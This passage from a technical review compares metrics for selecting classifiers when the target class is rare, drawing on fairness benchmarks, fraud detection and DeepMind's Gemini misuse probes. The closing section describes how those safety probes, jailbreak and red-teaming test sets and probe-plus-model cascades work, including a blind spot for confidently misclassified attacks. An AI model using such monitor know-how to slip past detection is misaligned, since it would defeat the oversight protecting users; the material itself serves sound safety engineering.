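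Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and more training epochs. Both undermine methods that give some examples extra weight. Long training can cancel the benefit of the weights, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theoretical model predicts. JTT is also vulnerable because it relies on its first model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, 19.1% of those mistakes came from the worst group, which makes up only 1.2% of the training data. If the first model trains for too long, it fits these examples too, leaving few useful mistakes for the second stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and fell when it was much shorter or longer.

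Selection by accuracy favours such settings because JTT tuned for the worst group has a lower average accuracy than plain training. On CelebA, the figures were 88.0% and 95.6%. A setting that makes JTT behave more like plain training therefore counts as an improvement when models are judged by average accuracy.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, soon repeated the comparison with seven methods on four datasets, trying 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset. Selecting by average instead of worst-group accuracy on the validation set lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, and JTT's by 19.7. When they selected by worst-group accuracy but limited the choice to weakly regularised models trained without early stopping, JTT lost 9.9 points, so weak regularisation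 may account for about half of JTT's loss.

Weaker regularisation cannot account for all of the loss from selecting by average accuracy. One of the seven methods, which discards training examples until all groups are the same size, lost only 1.5 points without strong regularisation, but 10.4 when Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy.

The results also weakened the case for the special algorithms, whose ranking held up less well than the effect of the selection metric. In this search, plain training reached 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA and JTT reached 75.6%. The earlier paper had reported 47.2% for plain training. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT was only 0.6 points better than plain training, so much of its original advantage probably came from comparison with a less thoroughly tuned baseline.

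### When the worst class can stand in for the worst group

Both 2021 papers concluded that developers needed a validation set with group labels. Such labels are expensive and require someone to know in advance which groups matter. In the 2023 benchmark, however, Yang and colleagues also tried selecting models by worst-class recall, which needs only class labels. This lowered performance by less than two points on average compared with selecting by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

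This works because the recall of a class is an average over its groups:

class recall = sum over groups of (group's share of the class × recall on the group).

A class's recall is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups, so worst-group accuracy can never exceed worst-class recall. A checkpoint that misses most of the rare class must have poor worst-group accuracy, and selecting by worst-class recall rules it out.

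The reverse does not hold, because good recall on a class can hide poor recall on a small group within it. In the 2021 experiments, plain training gave a recall of 89.1% for blond women and 47.2% for blond men in CelebA. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond training images, and with that mix, recall on the whole blond class would be about 87%. Missing every blond man would lower class recall by less than six points.

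Worst-class recall is thus a good substitute when the model does badly on a group mainly because it rarely predicts that group's class. A checkpoint that predicts the class more often will then usually do better on every group in that class. Worst-class recall is a poor substitute when the group is a small part of its class and the model fails on it for a reason specific to that group. An unsafe class may contain groups like this, such as a rare kind of harm that nobody has labelled.

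A classifier's worst-class recall can be much higher than its worst-group accuracy. CXRMultisite, a dataset of chest X-rays from two hospitals, was deliberately arranged so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the patients without it come from the other. A classifier that only recognised the hospital would have 90% recall on both classes, so its worst-class recall and balanced accuracy would both be 90%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

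About 1.5% of the patients in CXRMultisite have pneumonia, so its rare class is the closest in prevalence to unsafe behaviour among the 12 datasets. The selection metric made little difference on this dataset. Selecting by accuracy lost 8.2 points relative to the oracle, and selecting by worst-class recall lost 6.9. This is probably because the dataset has an artificial link between hospital and disease, which none of the metrics could reveal from class labels alone. Without that link, a rare class should make accuracy a worse guide, as it did on the other datasets, but the benchmark has no natural dataset this imbalanced to test this.

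Worst-class recall can also be a poor substitute for the oracle with a single algorithm. JTT reached 70.0% on the worst group of CelebA when Yang and colleagues selected with the oracle, but only 48.3% when they selected by worst-class recall. The oracle figure varies by about ten points between runs, but this gap of 21.7 points is still far larger than the average gap of less than two points.

The comparison also favours worst-class recall because Yang and colleagues scored every selection metric by worst-group accuracy, which can't be higher than worst-class recall. A developer who cares about the total harm from misses and false alarms would need a different comparison, in which another metric might do best.

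### More false alarms

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between a model's worst-group accuracy and its precision on the class where precision was lowest. Three of their results on CelebA, from models they selected with the oracle, show the size of the trade-off.

| Training algorithm | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision of either class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 24.4% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
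| Plain training | 62.6% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, while MMD is meant to make a model's internal features similar across groups. Models trained with Group DRO correctly identified many more of the blond men than plainly trained models did, but more of the people they labelled blond were not blond.

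This drawback would be much more serious if the positive class were rarer. The accuracy, balanced accuracy and precision that Yang and colleagues report imply that plain training wrongly called about 4% of non-blond people blond, and group DRO about 9%. If only 1% of people were blond, about 18% of plain training's positive predictions would be correct, compared with about 9% of group DRO's.

Worst-class recall, like balanced accuracy, does not account for prevalence. For the earlier detector with two normal distributions, both metrics are highest at a threshold of 1.00 whatever the prevalence. If only 0.01% of transcripts were unsafe, the detector would raise about 1,900 false alarms at that threshold for every unsafe transcript it caught. A developer who selects by worst-class recall therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, unless a miss is bad enough to justify that many.

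Yang and colleagues similarly warned that a model can have high worst-group accuracy but low worst-case precision, which they considered alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

### Chance in the worst score

Worst-class recall is also harder to measure than accuracy, because when unsafe examples are rare it is usually calculated from only a few of them. Suppose two detectors have true recalls of 60% and 70%, and their errors are independent. The weaker detector will score higher about 24% of the time if the validation set has ten unsafe examples, and about 6% of the time if it has 100. A grid search compares many candidates, which makes it more likely that a weak one will score highest by luck.

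Liu and colleagues tested how small a validation set they could use to tune JTT. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with 119 validation images, but it fell to 76.0% with half that number. On CelebA, it held up with 993 images, the smallest set they tried. So tuning for the worst group does not always need a large validation set, though performance can drop suddenly if the set is too small.

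*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) simulated a prediction task with overlapping groups, designed so that the overall loss conflicted with the loss on the worst group. It compared several learning algorithms, most of which repeatedly look for a group that the current model serves badly and add a correction for it. The main hyperparameter sets how large a group's shortfall must be before the algorithm corrects it. In this task, a correction that lowered the overall loss could make the smallest group worse off.

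With 26,000 training points, tuning for either the worst group's loss or the overall loss lowered the loss being targeted. With 260 points, tuning for the worst group became unreliable. For one algorithm, which makes random choices as it learns, it could produce a higher loss on the worst group than tuning for the overall loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune for the metric they care about if they have enough validation data, and say that the overall loss is often the safer target if they do not.

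That advice needs care when the unsafe class is rare, because the simulation measured prediction loss on an artificial curve, not recall on a rare class. If 1% of the transcripts in a validation set are unsafe, the overall loss mostly reflects the safe ones, so a developer who switched to it would replace a noisy metric with one biased towards models that rarely flag anything. Adding unsafe examples to the validation set and then weighting the error rates as Ferrer recommends reduces the noise without introducing that bias.

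The number of groups also matters, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance and tends to be lower when there are more scores. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) studied this with images redrawn in various styles, such as cloud patterns or Chinese painting. In the training data, most images of each class had one style, so a model could learn to recognise the style instead of the object. Each combination of class and style is a group, so eight classes in eight styles make 64 groups.

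They took the training method that discards examples until all groups are equally large and tuned it in three ways: by accuracy, by the accuracy of the worst group, and by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set with 64 groups.

| Dataset | Tuned by accuracy | Tuned by worst group | Tuned by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
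| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Tuning by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave the best result on five of the six datasets, and on birds it beat tuning by the single worst group by ten points. Some of the other differences are within the margin of error. Tuning by the single worst group did slightly worse than tuning by plain accuracy on four datasets, even though worst-group accuracy was the final measure of success. With 16 groups the pattern was less clear, and averaging the three worst beat using the single worst on only three of the six datasets.

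Mussard and colleagues attribute the poor results of selecting by worst-group accuracy partly to their search method, Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of settings it has already tried to choose the next ones. On hard datasets, the worst group's accuracy was often close to zero whatever the setting, so the scores did little to guide the search.

The fairly good result for plain accuracy is consistent with the 2023 benchmark because Mussard and colleagues used validation sets with 64 equally large groups, so accuracy gave each group the same weight.

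A detector with only a safe and an unsafe class has no set of worst groups to average. The nearest equivalent is balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the two classes. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, selecting by balanced accuracy lost only about one point more than selecting by worst-class recall. It is noisier than an average over several groups would be, because half of the score is still recall on the few unsafe examples.

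### Shortlisting by recall and then choosing by accuracy

Some developers combine the two kinds of metric. In *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) built a system for New York State's transport department that uses traffic cameras and weather forecasts to classify roads as severe snow, snow, wet, dry or poor visibility. Wet and dry roads are the most common. The team first shortlisted the models with the highest average recall over the five classes, which is balanced accuracy for more than two classes, and then chose the model with the highest accuracy from that shortlist.

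Sutter and colleagues started with recall because missing severe snow endangers travellers and because accuracy alone mostly reflects the common classes. The final system was 81.5% accurate. Its recall was 81.5% for severe snow, and ranged from 75.9% for wet roads to 90.1% for dry ones. They do not report which model they would have chosen by accuracy alone, so the benefit of the shortlist is unknown.

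Sutter and colleagues also used accuracy earlier, within each training run of their image networks. They kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy and used average recall only to compare the finished models. In Yang and colleagues' models, choosing checkpoints by accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15 points on average. Sutter and colleagues may have lost less, because they weighted the classes equally during training, but a shortlist of finished models cannot include a better checkpoint that they didn't save.

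The length of the shortlist also affects which model is chosen. In the worked example, balanced accuracy ranks the four candidates D, C, B, A, from best to worst. A shortlist of one gives D, which catches 90 of the 100 unsafe transcripts. A shortlist of two gives C, which catches 60, and a shortlist of three gives B, which catches 15. Each extra place gives accuracy more influence over the choice, so a developer using this method should decide how much recall they are willing to give up before setting the length.

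## Credit-card fraud and 45 other tasks: the model or the threshold

Choosing the wrong selection metric might do no lasting harm. A model chosen by accuracy may rank examples well and miss the rare ones only because it flags nothing that scores below 0.5. The detector with two normal distributions caught 10% of unsafe transcripts at its most accurate threshold and 84% at another, without retraining. Candidates B, C and D in the worked grid search could be a single model at three thresholds. If so, a developer who had picked B by accuracy could lower its threshold until it matched D.

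If this objection is right, moving the threshold should help a lot and leave the competing models about equally good. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, measured how much moving the threshold helps on credit-card fraud and 45 other tasks. The study never selects a model by accuracy, so its evidence on whether the models end up equally good is indirect and comes from comparing different kinds of model.

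### Nested splits

The fraud data are a much-used public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent (0.17%).

Musayev uses nested splits to keep the choice of threshold separate from the final test. The outer split is five-fold cross-validation, which holds out one fold as the test set each time. The inner split divides the other four folds into 80% for training and 20% for choosing the threshold. Each round therefore has about 315 frauds for training, 79 for choosing the threshold and 98 for testing.

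Musayev tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, keeps the one with the highest F1 on the inner validation set, and applies it to the test fold. The gain from tuning is the F1 on the test fold at that threshold minus the F1 there at 0.5. Both scores come from the same trained model, so only the threshold can account for the difference.

The study uses four kinds of model, all with ordinary, fixed settings: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Logistic regression adds up weighted features. The random forest averages 100 decision trees, while gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

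### No gain on fraud, the largest gain elsewhere

On the fraud data, the random forest was the best model in the comparison, and tuning its threshold did not help. Its F1 was 0.861 at the default threshold and 0.859 after tuning. On the other 45 tasks, threshold tuning did help random forests.

| Model | Gain in F1 from tuning, fraud data | Average gain, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.002 | +0.101 |
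| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Logistic regression | +0.045 | +0.044 |
| Neural network | +0.015 | +0.035 |

The random forest went from gaining nothing to gaining the most, although its gain varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 0.134).

A theorem from *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* helps explain this. If a model's probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. This follows from the definition of F1, which is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged examples plus the number of positive examples. Flagging one more example with probability q of being positive adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if q is more than half the current F1.

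The forest's best F1 on the fraud data is about 0.86, so its threshold should be about half that, or 0.43. Musayev's tuning chose 0.42 on average, which is close to the default of 0.5, so there was little to gain from tuning. On a task where the best F1 is only 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2, and the default would be much too strict. Tuning should therefore help most where models are weaker. Musayev's data weakly support this, with a correlation of −0.16 between the gain and AUPRC, which is higher for models that rank cases better.

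The theorem may also explain why calibration error did not predict the gain from tuning. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the transactions it gives a 30% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Musayev expected badly calibrated models to gain more from tuning, but over 540 runs the correlation between calibration error and gain was −0.087. The neural network had by far the largest calibration error and the smallest gain. Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a threshold of 0.2 if its best F1 is 0.4. Calibration error is also an average over all examples, most of which are easy negatives that score far below any sensible threshold.

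Musayev concludes that developers should always tune the threshold, since tuning requires no retraining and usually does little harm when it does not help. Averaged over folds, tuning raised F1 in 138 of the 180 task-model combinations and lowered it in 31.

The gain also depended on how rare the positive class was.

| Ratio of positives to negatives | Tasks | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Milder than 1:5 | 4 | −0.009 |
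| 1:5 to 1:15 | 16 | +0.045 |
| 1:15 to 1:40 | 7 | +0.120 |
| 1:40 to 1:100 | 6 | +0.100 |
| Beyond 1:100 | 12 | +0.045 |

Musayev suggests that gains shrink beyond 1:100 because the validation sets hold too few positives to set the threshold reliably, but says that the study does not demonstrate this. The data may also be partly responsible. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, including every task more imbalanced than 1:21. Musayev set the generator to ratios as extreme as 1:1000, yet the most imbalanced task came out at 1:178. The generator, a scikit-learn function, gives 1% of examples a random label by default, which would explain the discrepancy. If Musayev left that setting unchanged, most of the positives in the 12 most imbalanced tasks are mislabelled negatives that no threshold could separate from the other negatives.

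Musayev also uses the pattern to explain the fraud result, since the fraud data have a class ratio of 1:577. But logistic regression and gradient boosting gained as much on the fraud data as across the 45 tasks, so extreme imbalance alone cannot explain why the forest gained nothing.

Musayev calls the choice of tasks the study's main weakness. The 15 real tasks come from only three sources (handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine), because the computing environment blocked downloads of other datasets. The fraud experiment splits transactions at random instead of training on earlier ones and testing on later ones, as a bank would have to. The study also tunes for F1 and reports it, though F1 may not reflect how much harm each kind of error does in practice.

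### Tools for setting a threshold

The threshold-tuning tool in scikit-learn, `TunedThresholdClassifierCV`, works by cross-validation. A second tool, `FixedThresholdClassifier`, applies a threshold that the developer has already chosen.

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* shows what happens when a developer tunes on the training data by mistake. The example uses 1,000 loan applicants, and approving a bad one costs five times as much as refusing a good one. Cross-validation gives a threshold of 0.02, which cuts the total cost on test data from 232 to 134. Tuning on the training data gives 0.28 instead. The model fits its own training examples so well that a wide range of thresholds looks nearly perfect on them, so they say little about which threshold to use on new applicants.

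The same guide then tunes a threshold on the credit-card data, measuring benefit in euros instead of F1. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs €5, while accepting a fraudulent one loses its full amount. On half of the data, accepting everything yields €221,445. A logistic regression at the default threshold yields €260,787, and tuning its threshold raises this to €268,847. The model therefore added about €39,000, and tuning the threshold added about €8,000 more. The guide warns that such estimates can be unreliable with so few frauds, and recommends confirming them in a live trial.

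### What a new threshold cannot repair

Musayev's results on the fraud data include each model's highest recall at a precision of 90% or more. This measure depends only on how well the model ranks transactions, not on the threshold it was using.

| Model | F1 | AUROC | Highest recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, threshold 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.973 | 81.9% |
| Logistic regression, tuned threshold | 0.767 | 0.973 | 34.2% |
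| Gradient boosting, threshold 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.791 | 0% |
| Gradient boosting, synthetic frauds added, tuned threshold | 0.842 | 0.972 | 63.3% |

The random forest and logistic regression have the same AUROC. But if a bank requires nine in ten blocked transactions to be fraudulent, the forest can catch about 403 of the 492 frauds and logistic regression only about 168, and no choice of threshold lets logistic regression match the forest at that precision. Tuning raised the F1 of logistic regression from 0.721 to 0.767, about a third of the way to the forest's F1.

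AUROC misses the difference because it compares frauds with all 284,315 legitimate transactions. To catch 403 frauds at 90% precision, the forest can raise only about 45 false alarms, or 0.016% of legitimate transactions. Ranking a few dozen legitimate transactions above most of the frauds hardly lowers AUROC, but it can make the model unusable for the bank.

Gradient boosting trained without synthetic frauds did worse, and no threshold gave it a precision of 90%. Tuning its threshold would raise its F1 by 0.057, to about 0.65. Retraining it with synthetic frauds and then tuning the threshold gave an F1 of 0.842.

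In the first comparison, selecting by accuracy would have favoured the right model, the forest, while AUROC would have shown a tie. Musayev does not report accuracy, but the F1 scores imply that at a threshold of 0.5 the forest made at most about 160 errors and logistic regression at least about 215. The fraud data do not show accuracy leading to a bad choice of model, but they do show that a developer who has picked the wrong model, by whatever metric, cannot count on the threshold to correct it.

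The objection therefore holds for only some candidates. Class weights and regularisation can change how many examples a model flags while barely changing how it ranks them, as in the examples with two normal distributions. If a grid contains only such variants, selecting by accuracy and then retuning the threshold loses little. But if the candidates rank examples differently, because they are different kinds of model or stopped training at different points, retuning the threshold may not recover what was lost by selecting on accuracy.

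### Resampling and class weights

Developers can also change the training data. SMOTE, a popular method, creates synthetic positives by interpolating between a real positive and one of its nearest neighbours. Random oversampling duplicates real positives, and random undersampling discards negatives. Like class weights, all three make the positive class count for more in training.

Musayev reports that SMOTE raised F1 by an average of 0.076 over the 45 tasks. But the models trained with SMOTE had tuned thresholds, while the plain models used 0.5, so this gain includes the benefit of tuning. SMOTE's effect looks different when the gain is compared with that from tuning alone.

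| Model | Tuning alone | SMOTE and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |

Only the neural network did better with SMOTE than with tuning alone. Class weights were no better. Across the other three models, the average gain was 0.055 from class weights combined with tuning and 0.067 from tuning alone.

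Resampling, like class weighting, moves the best threshold. On the fraud data, the best threshold for gradient boosting after SMOTE was 0.984 on average, far above the default of 0.5. Musayev's search stopped at 0.99, so a higher threshold might have been better.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tuned the threshold for every method, including the plain baseline, so their comparison isolates the effect of resampling. These are some of their F1 scores.

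| Task and model | Plain | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | 0.677 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.590 |
| Death in intensive care, random forest | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.650 | 0.770 |
| Death in intensive care, neural network | 0.718 | 0.658 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Drug side effects in text, BERT | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.780 | not tested | 0.758 |

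Undersampling and SMOTE lowered F1 in every case shown. Oversampling and class weights helped some of the stronger models, including BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT's task is the closest of these to detecting unsafe text, but the model's gain from oversampling was 0.037, only slightly more than the spread between training runs. Chen and colleagues found that SMOTE lowered F1 for neural networks, contrary to Musayev. Their datasets had at most 14 negatives per positive, so the results may not carry over to much rarer classes.

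### F1 as a selection metric

F1 avoids the worst failure of accuracy, since a model that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. A developer can calculate F1 either at a threshold of 0.5 or at each candidate model's best threshold. The second is usually fairer, because the first penalises a good model for a threshold that the developer can change later.

F1 ignores true negatives and depends on prevalence. The next table uses the detector from the background section, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and varies only how common unsafe inputs are. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, an alternative to F1.

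| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, and F1 scores from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable. Prevalence can also change which candidate has the higher F1. In the worked grid search, where 1% of transcripts were unsafe, C had an F1 of 0.48 and D had 0.20. With the same error rates on a balanced validation set, C would have 0.75 and D 0.91.

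The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so a model that can barely identify a rare class gets a threshold close to zero. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* describes a system that tagged biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms, with a separate threshold for each term. For the term "Platypus", the maximum F1 was below 0.0005, and at the corresponding threshold the system applied the tag to more than a third of all test documents. A developer of a single detector would notice such a low F1 and discard the model, but it was easy to overlook in an average over thousands of terms.

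Small validation sets can cause the opposite error. When a model's scores are uninformative, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. But if the top-scoring example happens to be positive, flagging only that example can get a higher F1 on the validation set. The paper shows that this can happen whenever the set has fewer than (1 − p)/p² examples, where p is the prevalence. That is 9,900 examples at a prevalence of 1% and about 100 million at 0.01%. In simulations with a million examples per run, the chosen thresholds went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as the positive class became rarer. The paper calls this a winner's curse, because the threshold that scores best on the sample does so partly by luck.

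### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted labels and the true ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 on average for coin tossing, and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that researchers should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and they say it is high only if the classifier gets most positives and most negatives right. It also stays the same if the two class labels are swapped, whereas F1 changes. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to balanced accuracy, and Chicco and Jurman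 (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that it should replace AUROC as the standard metric.

In their 2020 paper, Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that the MCC formula gives 0/0 for a detector that flags nothing, but they show that zero is a sensible value in that case. They also acknowledge that MCC can fluctuate widely when predictions are extremely imbalanced.

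A further problem for rare unsafe behaviour is that the argument about all four cells loses most of its force. When nearly all examples are true negatives, TN, TN + FP and TN + FN are almost equal and cancel out of the formula, leaving approximately

MCC ≈ √(precision × recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and MCC is close to their geometric mean when failures are rare, so the two usually give similar rankings. In the worked grid search, MCC is 0 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.31 for D, so C is selected, as it is under F1. Both metrics also rank B above D, although D does less harm once a miss is worse than about nine false alarms. Neither metric lets the developer specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

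Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, also works with MCC but holds that MCC, AUROC and AUPRC measure different things, so none of them can replace another.

### Selection metrics compared directly

Canay also tested how much the choice among such metrics matters in 18 settings, with prevalence from 0.5% to 37%. Two of the settings keep all 492 frauds from the credit-card data but only some of the legitimate transactions. In each setting, Canay used each of seven metrics to choose among the same five candidates, three logistic regressions and two gradient-boosting models, over 12 random splits of the data. Canay then measured the chosen model's MCC on test data, at a threshold tuned on validation data.

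The seventh metric, SoftMCC, is Canay's own. It uses probabilities in the MCC formula instead of yes-or-no predictions, so a transcript with a probability of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a flag. Selection therefore doesn't require a threshold.

| Selection metric | Average test MCC of chosen model | Agreement between splits (1 = identical rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at best threshold | 0.564 | 0.44 |
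| AUPRC | 0.563 | 0.45 |
| MCC at best threshold | 0.563 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.560 | 0.52 |
| SoftMCC | 0.558 | 0.66 |
| MCC at 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.41 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. SoftMCC ranked the candidates most consistently from one split to the next, but the models selected with it were no better. The best and worst results differed by about 0.01, and a test across the 18 settings found no significant difference between the metrics.

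These results partly support the objection at the start of this section. The choice among these seven metrics matters little when the candidates are similar and calibrated and the developer retunes the threshold afterwards. Canay did not include accuracy, so the study does not show whether selecting by accuracy would have done much worse. With only five candidates, there was also limited room for a bad choice. Chance may matter more than the metric, since an earlier run on a different computer system sometimes produced different choices, and test MCC differed by up to 0.38.

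Selecting checkpoints gives more room for error. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small neural networks on 26 tabular datasets and asked whether to choose the checkpoint by validation loss or by the metric the developer cares about. They defined the shortfall as the gap in test score between the chosen checkpoint and the best one in the full training run, divided by the best one's score. When the goal was macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores of all classes) and the networks were trained with log loss, the shortfall exceeded these values in the worst 5% of runs.

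| | Checkpoint chosen by macro-F1 | Checkpoint chosen by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs to the end | 17.1% | 31.2% |
| Training stops after 20 epochs without improvement | 43.4% | 33.5% |

Choosing by the target metric worked better when all checkpoints were available, but worse when the same metric also decided when to stop training. This is probably because macro-F1 changes only when a prediction switches class, so it can stay flat while the loss is still falling. Stopping too early would be especially dangerous for a rare class. In the experiment by Francazi and colleagues, recall on the rare class was still zero after the network had learned the common one, and a stopping rule based on F1 could end training at that point. Developers could avoid this by letting training run to the end, or by using the loss to decide when to stop and F1 to choose among the saved checkpoints. Apicella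 and colleagues propose testing the second approach in future work.

The reversal did not appear for a larger network trained with log loss on two image datasets. There, macro-F1 was the better criterion under both procedures, with a shortfall of 2.1% against 21.0%. The study did not compare accuracy with F1 as criteria for the same goal.

Metrics disagree much more when the candidates include different ways of rebalancing the data. *CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 such methods on 73 real tabular datasets, using decision trees. The next table gives averages for the six datasets with more than 50 common examples for each rare one.

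| Method | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, no rebalancing | 74.6% | 0.740 | 0.426 |
| Single tree, random undersampling | 81.8% | 0.506 | 0.189 |
| Balanced random forest | 88.0% | 0.563 | 0.329 |
| SMOTE with bagging | 74.4% | 0.766 | 0.560 |
| Self-paced ensemble | 85.9% | 0.747 | 0.575 |

Random undersampling raised balanced accuracy by about seven points and lowered macro-F1 by 0.23. Liu and colleagues explain that discarding most of the common class improves recall on the rare one but produces many false alarms, which lower F1 more than balanced accuracy. The threshold is probably not the only cause, because AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, also fell, by more than half. Cluster Centroids and NearMiss, two undersampling methods that choose which examples from the common class to keep, lowered all three scores.

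A developer selecting by balanced accuracy would choose the balanced random forest, which trains each tree on an undersampled set. A developer selecting by macro-F1 would choose SMOTE with bagging, which trains many trees on different samples with synthetic positives added. Its balanced accuracy is almost 14 points lower. The self-paced ensemble, which trains its trees on common examples chosen partly by how hard they are to classify, has the highest AUPRC. It is also within about two points of the best balanced accuracy and 0.02 of the best macro-F1, so a developer unsure which metric to trust would lose little by choosing it.

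## Google DeepMind's misuse probes: choosing by a weighted error

F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient each fix how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. A developer who wants a different balance can choose the weights and state them, as Google DeepMind did when it built probes to catch people using its Gemini models for cyber-attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports the nine error rates behind each detector's score, so readers can check how the weights affected it.

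The probes score each prompt using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The DeepMind team compared them with three Gemini models that use the prompt's text to classify it as an attack or not. Checking every prompt with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of serving the first, whereas the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Requests for help with cyber-attacks are hard to identify because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. The findings informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini products.

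### Nine test sets and three weights

The team tested each detector on four sets of benign prompts and five sets of attacks.

| Test set | Contents | Weight | In the validation data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary traffic | everyday requests, such as coding | 50 | yes |
| Long ordinary traffic | coding requests padded with whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | 50 | no |
| Short hard negatives | harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | 2 | no |
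| Multi-turn hard negatives | conversations about security that never turn malicious | 2 | no |
| Short attacks | direct requests, such as how to carry out a particular hack | 5 | yes |
| Long attacks | harmful requests placed before, between or after code repositories | 5 | no |
| Multi-turn attacks | conversations that start innocently and escalate | 5 | no |
| Known jailbreaks | short attacks altered with published tricks for getting past safety measures | 5 | no |
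| Automated red teaming | short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 5 | no |

Even the short ordinary prompts in the test set differ from those used for validation, because they are all coding requests and the validation set has none. The team deliberately kept them different to avoid tuning thresholds on the kind of data it would test on.

The selection metric is a weighted average of error rates, meaning the false-positive rate on benign sets and the miss rate on attack sets:

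validation loss = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights.

The team's reason for the weights is that attacks are very rare, so a detector should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, though it may occasionally flag a harmless question about hacking. (The paper has "true negatives" where it must mean attacks.)

The weighted error gives the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate (50 against 5). Because the weights apply to rates, how much a single miss counts relative to a single false alarm depends on prevalence, as it does with balanced accuracy. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack adds about as much to the error as 1,000 false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, it adds about as much as ten. The paper gives no prevalence, so readers cannot tell how many false alarms the team considered as bad as one miss.

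### What the metric decides

For each trained probe, the team takes the threshold with the lowest validation loss. Since the validation data held only two of the nine kinds of prompt, the loss reduces to

(50 × false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on short attacks) / 55.

The weight of 2 for hard negatives therefore does not affect the choice of threshold. With 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks in the validation data, lowering the threshold reduces the loss if it adds fewer than about 1.7 false alarms for each extra attack it catches.

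The same loss is used to pick one probe out of 100 that share an architecture and differ only in their random seed, which determines the parameters' starting values. It is also used to guide the choice of two thresholds for a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. A cascade cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently classifies as safe, because the probe doesn't pass it to the language model.

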